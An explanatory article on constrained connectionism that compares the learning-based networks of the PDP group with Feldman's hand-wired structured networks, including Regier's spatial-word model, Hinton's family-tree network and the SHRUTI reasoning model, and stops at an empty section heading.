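# Constrained connectionism: neural networks with built-in domain structure that makes them easier to analyse

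## What a connectionist network is and what it means to analyse one

Constrained connectionism is a way of building neural networks in which a designer makes some parts by hand, using a theory of the task or findings from neuroscience, and the other parts learn from examples. The aim is to make a network that people can understand. The cognitive scientist Terry Regier, in *The human semantic potential* (1996), applied the approach to a network that learns words such as "above" and "through" from simple films of moving shapes. The approach belongs to connectionism, a branch of cognitive science whose followers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, use artificial neural networks to try to explain how the mind does intelligent things. Cognitive scientists often call these connectionist networks.

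### Units, weights and layers

A connectionist network is a set of simple units joined by weighted links. Each unit has a numerical activation, and each link has a weight that may be positive or negative. One unit's influence on another is its activation multiplied by the weight of the link between them. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, a unit with an activation of 1 and a link of weight 0.02 contributes 0.02 to the receiving unit. The receiving unit adds up these contributions from all the units linked to it and converts the sum into its own activation. Under the simplest rule, the unit is on (1) if the sum exceeds a threshold and off (0) otherwise.

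*Learning Perceptually-Grounded Semantics in the L0 Project*, Regier's early account of the spatial-word network, explains the geometry of a single unit with two inputs. Suppose the inputs are the coordinates x and y of a point in a picture, with y measured upwards, the weights are −1 and 2, and the threshold is 0. The sum is then −x + 2y, which is zero along the line y = x/2. The unit is on at (0.4, 0.6), where the sum is 0.8, and off at (0.8, 0.1), where the sum is −0.6. The unit therefore divides the picture along this line. The ratio of the weights sets the line's slope, and their signs determine which side turns the unit on. Changing the weights to 1 and −2 leaves the line in place but turns the unit off at the first point and on at the second.

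A line of this kind runs through the origin, (0, 0), unless something shifts it, such as a threshold other than zero. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, treat the threshold as one more weight, called a bias, on an extra input whose value is always 1. Regier instead shifts the line by subtracting the coordinates of a chosen point from x and y before they reach the unit. If the chosen point is the upper left corner of a box and the weights are 0 and 1, the line runs along the top of the box and moves with it. The unit is then on for every point higher than the top of the box, which is a crude meaning for "above".

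Some tasks need more than one line. The standard example is exclusive-or, where the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the four possible inputs are drawn as the corners of a square, the two "on" cases are at opposite corners, so no single line can separate them from the other two. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) gives a solution with one extra unit between the inputs and the output. Both inputs feed this unit with weights of 1, and its threshold is 1.5, so it comes on only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives each input with a weight of 1 and the extra unit with a weight of −2. When one input is on, the output unit's sum is 1 and it comes on. When both are on, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and it stays off. Units between the inputs and the output, whose roles are set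 by training, make up a hidden layer.

A person can work out the weights for exclusive-or by hand. For larger networks the usual method is back-propagation, which needs a smooth activation curve instead of an all-or-nothing step. In the forward pass, activation runs from the inputs to the outputs, and the trainer compares the result with the desired one. The backward pass then assigns every unit an error signal. For an output unit, this is the desired activation minus the actual one, multiplied by the slope of the activation curve at that point. A hidden unit has no desired activation, so its error signal is the sum of the error signals of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the weight of the connecting link, with the total multiplied by the hidden unit's own slope. Each weight then changes by a small constant (the learning rate) times the error signal of the receiving unit times the activation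 of the sending unit.

The two-input unit can illustrate one training step. Its weights are still −1 and 2, and its activation follows the common S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^−s), where s is the weighted sum of its inputs. At (0.8, 0.1) the sum is −0.6, which gives an activation of 0.35. If the target is 1, the error signal is 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.15. With a learning rate of 1, the weights become −0.88 and 2.01, the activation rises to 0.38, and the line tilts slightly towards the point. Training repeats such steps over many examples. One of the networks in the *Nature* paper on back-propagation needed 1,425 passes through its 64 inputs.

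Rumelhart and colleagues observe that a designer can fix any number of a network's weights, and that the error still passes back through the fixed links to the weights that can still change. Training a network that is partly designed and partly learned depends on this property. Perceptrons, an earlier kind of network, had "feature analysers" between input and output, with connections that designers fixed by hand. Rumelhart and colleagues deny that these were true hidden units, because they did not learn representations.

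### Local and distributed representation

Once training has set the weights, one can ask what a particular unit stands for. It would be most convenient if each unit stood for one entity. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation and grant that it is easy to understand, because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge in it. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity across many units stands for each entity, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many entities. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, regards one concept per neuron and full distribution as two extremes.

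Encoding the position of a dot on a sheet of paper illustrates the strengths of each scheme. A local code divides the sheet into small separate zones and assigns a unit to each. It is easy to read, but its precision grows only with the square root of the number of units, so doubling the precision takes four times as many. Hinton and colleagues compare this with a code of large, overlapping circular zones, in which a dot turns on every unit whose zone contains it. Precision then grows in direct proportion to both the number of units and the radius of the zones, provided that the dots are few and far apart. The units together locate the dot more precisely, but inspecting any one of them reveals rather little about where it is.

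Whether a code is local also depends on what it represents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a network that identifies animals from input units for features such as "has hooves" and "swims". The input code is local for features but distributed for animals, since representing a horse takes the whole row of units.

Training often produces distributed codes in the hidden layer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce written English. It represented vowels and consonants as two characteristic patterns across all the hidden units, rather than in dedicated units. But individual hidden units can also learn recognisable features. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on the relationships in two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. Given a person and a relationship,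 such as Colin and "has aunt", it had to produce the right relative. Six hidden units encoded the first person. After training, one of them mainly separated English from Italian people, another encoded generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. The input contained none of this information, because each person simply had a separate input unit. The network also gave correct answers for the four facts, out of 104, that the researchers had held back from training. They made the network easier to interpret by shrinking every weight by 0.2 per cent after each change, so that only useful weights stayed large.

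### Degrees of analysability

A network is analysable when a person can state what its parts compute and use that statement to predict how the network will behave. Analysability comes in degrees, and the exclusive-or network is small enough to illustrate all of them.

At the lowest degree of analysis, we know what the parts do. For example, we can tell from its threshold that the hidden unit in that network computes "both inputs are on".

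A more demanding degree of analysis requires these functions to predict behaviour, including behaviour that nobody has yet observed. If the hidden unit detects two active inputs and suppresses the output, then removing it should leave a network that comes on for one active input or for two. It does, because without the −2, two active inputs give a sum of 2, which is above the threshold of 0.5. A wrong description of the hidden unit would probably have failed this test.

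At the highest degree, a person can check the whole network against a theory of the task that does not depend on the network. For exclusive-or, this theory is a truth table with four rows. Few interesting tasks have such a complete theory.

A network may reach only the lowest of these degrees. Hinton and colleagues warn that it is easier to think one understands a network that a designer has wired by hand, but that "this understanding can often be illusory" if the network's behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences. A label on a unit is a hypothesis that has to be tested by prediction.

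In trained networks, even finding the functions is usually difficult. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to the networks learning complicated statistical cues whose importance often varies with context. Researchers may then describe patterns of activity rather than single units. In Jeffrey Elman's networks, which learned to predict the next word of a sentence, nouns such as "boy" and "cat" produced hidden patterns that were more similar to one another than to the patterns for verbs. Networks that start from different random weights often arrive at similar groupings, even when their individual weights have little in common. Researchers can learn about a network from these patterns without identifying what any single unit does.

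### Why spatial words are the test case

Regier's test case was words for spatial relations. In "the circle is above the square", the square is the landmark (the reference object) and the circle is the trajector (the object located relative to it). The network receives a scene with the landmark and trajector marked and has to learn which of these words describe it.

Such words form small closed sets, which speakers seldom add to. Regier's early network covered eight English terms: "above", "below", "on", "off", "inside", "outside", "to the left of" and "to the right of". Each term had its own output unit, so the network's output representation was local by design.

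The relations are also easy to draw. In *The Human Semantic Potential*, a 1997 review that shares its title with Regier's book, Tabor points out that a model of language learning in context must encode part of the world as well as part of the language, and that two-dimensional scenes in low-resolution graphics are a natural place to start. Tabor also notes that these scenes help analysis because one can say exactly what correct generalisation would be. "Outside", for example, should cover only and all the positions that the landmark does not contain. A researcher can therefore reach the highest degree of analysability, at least for that word, by moving the trajector across the whole picture, recording the output at each position and comparing the resulting map with the definition.

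Some other words can't be defined by geometry alone. In *Miniature Language Acquisition*, Feldman, Lakoff and colleagues (1990) proposed learning from pairs of pictures and sentences as a shared test problem for cognitive science. They chose flat geometric scenes because they could find nothing simpler, but still had trouble with "over". A circle may count as "over" a square when a triangle seems to support the circle, but not when the triangle is removed, and dialects of English differ on this.

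The test is hard for a designer because languages divide space differently. *Learning Object-Relative Spatial Concepts in the L0 Project* (Regier, 1991) gives the example of Mixtec, an indigenous language of Mexico that describes locations with the names of body parts. The region above a tree is the tree's "head", but for a long horizontal object, speakers use the word for an animal's back, so English "above" corresponds to two Mixtec terms. Conversely, the Mixtec word for "belly" corresponds to two English terms. It means the area in front of an upright object, where a human's belly would be, but the area below a horizontal one, where a dog's would be. A network with the English categories built in would have no category that matches this word.

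Feldman and colleagues concluded that, in general, a system with too much built-in structure cannot learn some languages, and that with too little the task most likely becomes intractable.

### Three positions and four questions

Connectionists of the 1980s and 1990s took three positions on how much structure to build into a network. In the unconstrained networks of Rumelhart, Hinton and their colleagues, the designer chooses the number of units and layers, and back-propagation determines what the hidden units represent. In Jerome Feldman's structured connectionism, the designer lays out the units and links by hand and gives most units a stated meaning. Regier's constrained connectionism builds in a few structures, such as parts that measure angles between objects, and trains the layers that receive their output.

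The positions differ on four questions. Can a person interpret the trained network? Do the built-in constraints explain anything about the task, or do they only restate what the designer assumed? How much do the constraints reduce performance? Could an unconstrained network be analysed just as well after training?

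## The case for leaving structure to learning

A designer who does not know what structure a task needs can leave nearly all of it to training. The best-known defence of this choice is *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986), a two-volume book from a research group that began meeting at the University of California, San Diego, in 1982. The title, often shortened to PDP, was the group's name for its models, in which many simple units work at the same time, usually with distributed representations.

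Earlier accounts of learning, as Rumelhart and McClelland describe them, assumed that a learner formulates explicit rules, usually with the help of much innate knowledge. In a PDP model, learning only has to find connection strengths that let the network act as though it followed the rules. Their example network learned the past tense of English verbs. One set of units represented the sound of the root form, another the sound of the past tense, and training adjusted the connections between them. After learning a few common verbs and then many more, the network added "-ed" to verbs it had not been trained on. It also began to make errors such as "camed" on irregular verbs that it had previously got right. Young children make the same kind of error, which researchers had taken as strong evidence that children learn a rule, but the network made it without containing a rule or any unit that stood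 for one.

Rumelhart and McClelland deny that this makes the mind a blank slate. They allow a network to start with any connections evolution has given it, as long as experience can still change them. If parts of the network specialise, its starting state and environment both determine how.

### Designers may choose the wrong units

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, points out that no one specifies the values of the hidden units, even during training, so the network itself "decides" what they compute. Smolensky also gives a reason to expect a designer to choose badly. People describe a task using concepts they have words for, so the obvious design assigns a unit to each concept. But a single unit can do only very simple arithmetic. A network of word-like units, linked according to how strongly the concepts are associated, might predict how quickly people name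 words, but it could not answer questions or judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

Conventional programs perform complicated operations on symbols with simple meanings. A network's operations are simple, so Smolensky concludes that the complexity must lie in what its units mean. These units stand for features finer than concepts, and each concept is a pattern across many of them. On this view, a designer who starts from concepts is describing the task in the wrong terms.

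Smolensky offers this as a hypothesis, motivated by a "hunch" that would take at least a decade to assess. It counts less against Regier than against a designer who gives most units the meaning of a word, because Regier's built-in parts measure quantities such as angles, which are not spatial words. Smolensky also objects that nobody knows what architecture the brain uses for most cognitive tasks, but he allows that visual and spatial tasks may be exceptions.

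An example from the PDP group's own work supports this argument. McClelland (1988), in *Connectionist Models and Psychological Evidence*, recalls an earlier hand-designed model of reading, which had separate units for letter features, letters and whole words. It explained why people perceive letters better in a pronounceable non-word such as "mave" than in a random string. "Mave" partly activates the units for similar words such as "gave", "save" and "male", and these send activation back to the letters they share with it. The word units seemed necessary, at least to explain why real words have a further advantage. But in 1977, four years before the model appeared, the psychologist James Anderson had pointed out that a network can favour familiar patterns, such as words, without a separate unit for each one, because learning adjusts its weights to strengthen and complete those patterns. The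 designers had built in a part that the explanation did not need, although this does not prove that people lack such a part.

The past-tense network was the next step in this line of work, and it used neither word units nor rules. McClelland concedes that critics had "amply documented" its shortcomings and that it was not a correct model of how people form the past tense. He values it for showing that rule-like behaviour has another possible explanation.

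Training can also find a better design than the network's designers had in mind. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks to detect whether a string of ones and zeros is symmetric about its centre, and found to their surprise that two hidden units are always enough. They had not thought of the solution the networks learned, though it is easy to understand once explained. In a simplified version for six-digit strings, one hidden unit has the weights 1, 2, 4, −4, −2 and −1. Every symmetric string then gives a total of zero. For example, 101101 gives 1 + 4 − 4 − 1 = 0. No asymmetric string gives zero, because each possible half of the string has a different total. The other hidden unit has the same weights with the signs reversed, so any asymmetry turns on one of the two units, which then turns off the output.

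### What a network can learn from family trees

When a designer builds a feature into a network, we learn nothing about the data by finding it there after training. If the network starts from small random weights and its input gives no hint of the feature, the network must have learned it from the examples, possibly with help from the architecture. For this reason, Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, removed from the family-tree network's input every cue that might have suggested the right features.

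The English and Italian trees have the same shape. The network has 24 input units for the first person and 12 for the relationship, such as father or niece. Each group feeds its own set of six hidden units. Both sets feed a central layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of six and then 24 output units, one for each possible answer. Only one person unit is on at a time, so the input makes any two people equally similar. To answer well, the network has to encode each person as a pattern across only six units that is useful for working out relationships.

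Hinton trained the network on 100 facts, going through them 1,500 times, and then tested it on the four he had held back. He did this twice, starting from different random weights. The network got all four right in one run and three in the other.

The network could do this using the person units that came to encode generation and branch of the family. The generation unit has a low, middle or high activation, one level for each of the three generations. Units in the central layer can combine such a feature with the relationship. For example, if the first person is old and the relationship is "has husband", the answer must also be old. Hinton calls this a micro-inference, and it applies to many facts at once, including ones the network has never seen.

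A method that relied on direct correlations between the first person and the answer would have done very badly on the test. In training, the first person in each test fact had never appeared with the correct answer but had appeared with other answers, so the correlations favoured wrong answers. In all four test cases, the network also slightly activated the corresponding person in the other family. This error fits Hinton's interpretation of the hidden units, most of which ignore nationality and so give an English person and the Italian in the same position nearly the same code.

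None of the six units that represent the first person encodes that person's sex, though a designer would probably have included a unit for it. Hinton suggests this is probably because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is female regardless of whose aunt she is. One of the six relationship units only predicts the sex of the answer. Hinton expects that adding a word such as "spouse" would have made the network more likely to encode the first person's sex as well, because it would then help to narrow down the answer.

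This is good evidence that back-propagation can discover useful features, but it comes from two runs with four test questions each. Hinton also chose the separate groups for people and relationships and the narrow layers of six units, an arrangement he calls "somewhat arbitrary", so the examples alone did not determine the result. He wanted to say that the training set implicitly contained the information about how to generalise, but this would require a general theory of how to generalise from examples, and he knew of none. He could show only that the procedure generalised sensibly in particular domains.

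### One learning rule for many tasks

Learning also makes a model simpler to specify. When modellers set weights by hand, each weight is a choice they could have made differently, so they try to keep the weights as uniform as possible. McClelland notes that a network that learns can have any weights, because the model's simplicity lies in its single learning principle. Rumelhart and colleagues used back-propagation for tasks including multiplying binary digits, playing noughts and crosses, recognising characters and performing sequences of actions. The psychologist Dominic Massaro objected that networks flexible enough to fit any result explain very little.

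Rumelhart and colleagues used the same learning rule across these tasks but changed the architecture. In one experiment, they trained a network to tell a T from a C at any position and in four orientations. Each letter consisted of five squares, and the distances between pairs of squares were the same for both letters, so the network had to combine information from at least three squares. They connected each hidden unit to a three-by-three patch of squares and forced all the hidden units to have the same weights, so whatever the network learned in one place would apply everywhere.

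Within these limits, different runs found different solutions. Some solutions detected the part of the T that sticks out. In the most common one, each hidden unit is on unless the letter touches its patch. A T is less compact than a C, so it turns off 21 units while a C turns off 20, and the output depends on this difference. Few designers would have chosen this method.

The T and C network shows that the PDP researchers were willing to build in knowledge of a task when it helped. McClelland says the initial architecture can "greatly facilitate learning and generalization" if its constraints suit the problem, although he says researchers usually try to find out how much a network can learn with minimal prewiring. The PDP researchers therefore disagree with Regier about how much structure to build in, and what kind.

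### The bitter lesson

In the short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) makes a similar argument about artificial intelligence as a whole. He writes that the main lesson of 70 years of research is that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because computation keeps getting cheaper. Over a typical research project, the amount available looks roughly constant, and building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the others.

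Researchers could in principle combine the two approaches, but Sutton argues that time spent on one is taken from the other, that people become committed to the approach they have invested in, and that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method and make it worse at using extra computation.

The essay supports this with four examples. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with search and learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced methods that looked for edges and simple solid shapes.

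Sutton tells researchers to stop building in "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". Regier's angle-measuring parts are a simple way to think about space, so the advice applies to constrained connectionism. But Sutton's vision example is less clear-cut than his others, because he acknowledges that modern vision networks still build in convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in an image. The T and C network had this structure in 1986. Convolution builds in knowledge about space, and it remained in use as growth in computation made other built-in knowledge obsolete.

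Defenders of the bitter lesson have since applied it to large language models. The blog post *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI* (2025) responds to an article that called xAI's model Grok 3 "Another Win For The Bitter Lesson", and mentions an earlier one that drew the same moral from GPT-4. The post also complains that Sutton's opening sentence does not say what general methods are more effective than. The rest of Sutton's essay makes clear that he is comparing them with methods that build in human knowledge. He compares them by performance, so a win of this kind does not show whether anyone understands the winning system.

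### Nothing guarantees a readable result

The defenders of learning admit this weakness. Smolensky lists the difficulty of analysing connectionist models among the reasons to doubt that they can contribute to the study of human competence. If he is right about the meanings of units, the difficulty is permanent, because any description of the network in ordinary concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise. McClelland describes what a network learns as "completely implicit" and inseparable from the machinery that does the processing. Hinton, in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, says the aim is for hidden units to represent important features of the task, but back-propagation does not require them to be features people would recognise.

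Rumelhart and colleagues report that hidden units are often "not readily interpreted", especially when a network has more of them than it needs. Their work on binary addition shows why a designer might want spare units anyway. The task was to add two two-digit binary numbers, as in 11 + 11 = 110 (3 + 3 = 6). They first worked out a design with two hidden units, one for the carry from each column. When they trained networks of this size, some arrived at essentially the same design. But about half the time, the trained network used the wrong hidden unit for the right-hand column, lost a carry and answered 100 (4) to 11 + 11. Adding a third hidden unit solved the problem every time but made the network harder to interpret.

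The researchers could describe two of the three hidden units in one trained network. One is on when neither number has a 1 in its right-hand column, and the other is on when the sum is less than two. They called the conditions for the third unit "more complex" and gave no rule for it. But the activations they list for all 16 possible inputs show that it is on only when the sum is less than four, so its state is always the opposite of the answer's leftmost digit. The researchers had the complete record of a tiny network, on a task with a known theory, and still did not give this rule. Back-propagation would have reduced the error just as well if no such rule existed.

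## Feldman's structured connectionism: networks wired by design

A designer can avoid unexplained hidden units by deciding what each unit stands for before the network runs. Jerome Feldman, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, built networks this way in the 1980s. McClelland credits Feldman with the term "connectionist models", which became widely known through *Connectionist Models and Their Properties*, a 1982 paper by Feldman and Dana Ballard. In Feldman's structured connectionism, the designer works out what computation a task needs before laying out the units and links. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) treats learning as a way to improve a designed network, not as a substitute for designing one.

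### The 100-step argument

People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs. At 5 milliseconds per step, half a second allows only 100 steps in a row. The AI programs of the 1980s needed millions of steps for such tasks and performed them less generally.

The argument limits the number of successive steps but not the number of simultaneous ones, so the brain must do most of the work in parallel. An ordinary computer stores knowledge in a passive memory, and a processor fetches items from it one at a time. Feldman argues that such a machine built from neurons would be many orders of magnitude too slow.

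Neurons also send very little information to one another. At 100 spikes per second, a neuron conveys about five bits, enough to pick out one letter of the alphabet. It cannot transmit a description of a scene or a sentence, so the knowledge must lie in the pattern of connections. This is why Feldman and Ballard's models are called connectionist.

None of this requires wiring the network by hand, since a trained PDP network also gives its answer in a few parallel steps. Feldman therefore needs a further argument, which he directs at "holographic" models, in which every concept is a pattern across all the units of a memory. If "grandmother" and "the White House" are both such patterns, thinking of one's grandmother at the White House superimposes them, and it may no longer be possible to tell which concepts the network is representing. The network could process the concepts one at a time, but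 this would use up the limited number of steps.

Fully distributed concepts also need many links. If each of the 100 units that represent a concept has to reach 50 other places, the network needs 5,000 links. With a single unit in between, it needs only 150.

These objections are much weaker against the PDP group's actual networks. Hinton's family-tree network, for example, used distributed patterns only in its small hidden layers. Feldman acknowledges that every model at the time used some units that each had a single meaning, and he regards the remaining disagreement as largely about research strategy.

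### One unit for each value

Feldman and Ballard's basic design rule is the unit/value principle, under which the designer assigns a separate unit to each possible value of a quantity. The unit's activation represents confidence that the quantity has that value. To represent colour, for example, a network has one unit for red, another for orange and so on, instead of a single unit whose activation encodes the colour as a number. The designer can then link the "red" unit to a "tomato" unit without also linking the "green" one. The network can also represent two possible colours at once by partly activating both units.

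The principle needs too many units if taken literally. Feldman considers six properties that the visual system detects at each point of an image: orientation, intensity, hue, depth, direction of motion and size. Ten values for each property give a million combinations per point. The eye sends signals from about a million points, so representing every combination at every point would take 10^12 units, ten times Feldman's figure for the number of neurons in the brain.

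Feldman makes each unit precise about one property and vague about the others. With only two properties, size and orientation, and ten values for each, having a unit for every combination would take 100 units. Two sets of 20 units are enough if one set distinguishes all ten sizes but only two broad ranges of orientation, and the other does the reverse. A shape turns on one unit in each set, and together these give its exact size and orientation. With all six properties, the same method reduces the number of units per point from 1,000,000 to 1,920.

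The saving causes a problem when two shapes appear at the same point. If their sizes fall in the same broad range and their orientations do too, two units turn on in each set, and nothing indicates which size belongs with which orientation.

Feldman estimates that between three and 100 units represent each concept in the brain. About 100,000 neurons die each day, so a concept that depended on a single neuron could disappear overnight. Storing it in three to five neurons would almost remove this risk. Feldman still draws one unit per concept in his diagrams, because such networks are easier to understand and behave in nearly the same way.

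### Competition between units

A network often has to select one of several interpretations. Structured networks do this with winner-take-all groups, in which each unit inhibits all the others, so the most active unit tends to suppress the rest.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that people see in one of two ways, depending on which corner seems nearer. When the view flips, all the corners and edges change apparent depth together. The network has 138 links and 26 units, 13 for each view. In each set of 13, eight represent the orientation of the corners, four represent which of two corners is closer, and one represents the whole cube. Links with positive weights join units for the same view, and each unit inhibits its counterpart in the other view.

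The designers chose the weights by hand, so we can work out why a view is stable. Each corner unit has incoming connections with a weight of 0.2 from each of three neighbouring corner units and 0.3 from a depth unit. If all the units for one view are fully on and the others are off, each active corner unit receives a total of 0.9 from these four units and sends −0.575 to its counterpart in the other view, so the losing units stay off. The network always settles on the same view if all the units update at once, but either view can win if they update in random order.

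Gary Cottrell used the same mechanism to choose between meanings of words. In "Bob threw a ball", the word "threw" activates units for "propel" and "sponsor", and "ball" activates "sphere" and "dance". The more common meanings have stronger links, and "propel" and "sphere" also support each other, so they win. If the sentence continues with "for charity", the new words activate "dance", which inhibits "sphere". "Propel" then loses the support of a suitable object, and the network switches to the meaning in which Bob hosted a dance.

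### How a network answers a question

Competition is not enough to store a fact such as "ham tastes salty", which connects an object, a property and a value. Lokendra Shastri, who worked with Feldman at Rochester, represented each fact with a unit linked to all three, which becomes active when any two of them are. Diagrams of these networks show such units as triangles.

Suppose someone is choosing a wine to go with ham and needs to know how ham tastes. A routine for ordering wine begins by turning on the units "ham" and "has taste". The triangular unit that joins "ham", "has taste" and "salty" now has two active inputs, so it comes on and activates "salty". The triangular unit that joins "pea", "has taste" and "sweet" has only one active input and stays off. "Salty" passes activation to a winner-take-all group of possible answers, where it suppresses "sweet", and the routine uses the result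 to choose the wine.

This takes only a few steps, and adding facts about other foods does not increase the number, because all the triangular units receive their inputs at the same time. The links also work in reverse, so the same network can identify a pink, salty food as ham.

Shastri's network could also weigh conflicting evidence. If Quakers tend to be pacifists and Republicans tend not to be, a strict logical rule gives no clear answer about a Quaker who is a Republican. The network instead combined the strengths of the two tendencies. Shastri wrote a program that translated a list of statements into units and links, so he did not have to wire every fact by hand. The designer had to find a wiring pattern that would give correct inferences and check it.

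### SHRUTI: reasoning with synchronised units

Triangular units suit lasting facts, but people also understand facts they have just heard. *From Simple Associations to Systematic Reasoning* (Shastri and Ajjanagadde, 1990) gives an example from Little Red Riding Hood. The wolf is about to attack when it hears woodcutters nearby and decides to wait. Readers understand why at once, although a full explanation has about eight steps: the girl would scream, the woodcutters would hear her, they would come to help, and so on.

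To draw such inferences, a network has to keep track of who did what. If it represents "John gave Mary Book1" (a particular book) by turning on the units for John, Mary and Book1, it cannot distinguish this from "Mary gave John Book1". A permanent unit for every possible combination of people, roles and objects would need far too many links, and the network has no time to grow new links in the middle of a sentence.

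Shastri and Ajjanagadde's model, later named SHRUTI, solves this by using the timing of activity. Each active unit fires in a regular rhythm, and the units for a role and its filler fire at the same moment in each cycle. For "John gave Mary Book1", the unit for the giver fires with the unit for John, the recipient with Mary, and the object given with Book1. The three pairs fire at different moments, which keeps them separate.

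The network also contains the rule that someone who receives an object then owns it. The designer encodes this rule with two links, from "recipient" to "owner" and from "object given" to "object owned". A unit that receives a rhythmic input begins to fire in time with it. After one cycle, "owner" is therefore firing with Mary and "object owned" with Book1, which means that Mary owns Book1. There is no link from "giver", because the giver has no role in the resulting ownership. Another pair of links encodes the rule that owners can sell what they own. If a cycle lasts 10 milliseconds, the roles fire in step with their fillers as follows:

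| Time | In step with John | In step with Mary | In step with Book1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | giver | recipient | object given |
| After 10 ms | giver | recipient, owner | object given, object owned |
| After 20 ms | giver | recipient, owner, possible seller | object given, object owned, object for sale |

Inference follows from the network's links, without a separate step for looking up or choosing rules. Many rules can operate at once, so the time an inference takes depends on the length of the chain of reasoning, not on the number of rules in the network.

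SHRUTI can also work backwards from a question. Dietz, Krizanc and colleagues (1993), in *A Lower Bound Result for the Common Element Problem and Its Implication*, trace how it handles the question of whether Mary can sell Book1. In the first cycle, "possible seller" fires with Mary and "object for sale" with Book1. In the second, activity passes back along the rule about selling, which in effect tests whether Mary owns Book1. In the third, activity reaches both "give" and "buy", so the network checks at the same time whether someone gave Mary the book and whether she bought it.

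The network stores the fact that John gave Mary Book1. The unit for this fact comes on only if it receives uninterrupted input for a whole cycle. Each role that has a filler in the question interrupts this input, unless the filler in the stored fact fires at the same moment as the role and blocks the interruption. "Recipient" fires with Mary and "object given" with Book1, so both interruptions are blocked. The question does not specify a giver, so that role does not fire and causes no interruption. The fact unit comes on, and a positive signal travels forward through "own" to "can sell". Another stored fact, that Mary owns Ball1, does not match because "object owned" is firing with Book1.

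### Limits that SHRUTI predicts

Each person or object needs its own moment in the cycle, so only a few can be involved in the reasoning at once. The maximum is the length of the cycle divided by the precision with which units synchronise. With a 10-millisecond cycle and 1-millisecond pulses, Shastri and Ajjanagadde obtained an ideal limit of ten, which they reduced to about seven to allow for noise. This agrees with the psychologist George Miller's well-known 1956 estimate of how many items people can keep in mind.

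The agreement is weak evidence for the model, because Shastri and Ajjanagadde knew Miller's number when they chose these values. In *Neurally motivated constraints on the working memory capacity of a production system* (1992), Shastri later used recordings from the visual cortex of cats, which showed synchronised rhythms with cycles of up to 28 milliseconds. He conservatively assumed that units count as synchronised if they fire within a 6-millisecond window. These figures give a limit of just under five, but Shastri put the limit at about ten, which would require a window of about 3 milliseconds. The model is therefore compatible with a fairly wide range of limits.

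SHRUTI also predicts that the same relation can appear in only about three active facts at once, so someone should have trouble reasoning quickly about four different acts of giving, even if they involve few people. There may also be a trade-off between the number of people or objects and the length of the reasoning, because small differences in link delays gradually push units out of step. Shastri and Ajjanagadde calculate that if each link can shift the timing by 5 per cent of a pulse, chains of four steps are safe with seven people or objects, and chains of ten steps with five. These are worst-case figures, and the model can improve on them by using a group of units for each role.

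Another prediction is that people should become slower to answer questions that depend on certain forms of rule as they learn more. One example is the rule that if x loves y and y loves z, then x is jealous of z. To find out whether John is jealous of Tom, one has to look for a person whom John loves and who loves Tom. The question does not name this person, so one has to check whether the list of people John loves and the list of people who love Tom share a name. Dietz and colleagues prove that the time needed to compare two such lists grows with their length if the number of processors is only proportional to that length. They conclude that no network whose size is proportional to its store of knowledge can answer all such questions in a time that does not depend on the size of the store.

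However, the proof depends on how the network compares names. Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not hold if the items are whole numbers of limited size, and a designer could number the people represented in the network. The conclusion may therefore apply to fewer networks than they suggest.

The experimental evidence is limited. The psychologist Jacques Sougné built a related model in which the brain's rhythms and the precision of synchronisation also limit reasoning. He also ran an experiment that varied the number of successive synchronies a problem required, and the results seemed to agree with the model's predictions. Shastri and Ajjanagadde argue that the brain has the mechanisms SHRUTI requires, since neurons in the visual cortex fire in synchrony, but they do not claim that it encodes rules and facts as SHRUTI does.

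### Readable units and unpredictable networks

These networks are easier to analyse mainly because the designer knows what each unit is supposed to mean. Goldsmith (1998), discussing what connectionist models explain, cites Feldman and Ballard's work as an example of models whose parts correspond fairly transparently to claims about the mind. If the "owner" unit fires at the wrong moment, either the theory of ownership or the designer's implementation of it is wrong.

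This also makes errors easier to trace. Suppose the food network outputs "sweet" for ham. The designer can check whether the triangular unit for the fact about ham came on. If it did not, one of its input links is probably missing or too weak. If it did, the designer can next check its link to "salty", and then the competition between the answers. Feldman and colleagues wrote a graphical program for this purpose, which showed the activation of many units as the network ran and displayed a unit's links and weights when the user clicked on it. They compared it to debugging tools for ordinary software.

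They needed such a program because a network's behaviour can be hard to predict even when the meaning of every unit is known. Units influence one another in loops and may update in random order. A network can oscillate instead of settling on an answer. Winner-take-all groups are especially sensitive to their weights, and the same inhibition may let the strongest unit win from one starting state but not from another.

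Feldman (1985), in *Energy and the Behavior of Connectionist Models*, calls it "exceedingly difficult" to establish that a connectionist model behaves correctly. For a restricted class of networks, he uses a quantity similar to energy in physics to help prove how they behave. If every change lowers this quantity, the network cannot cycle forever and must eventually settle.

### Can a hand-wired network learn?

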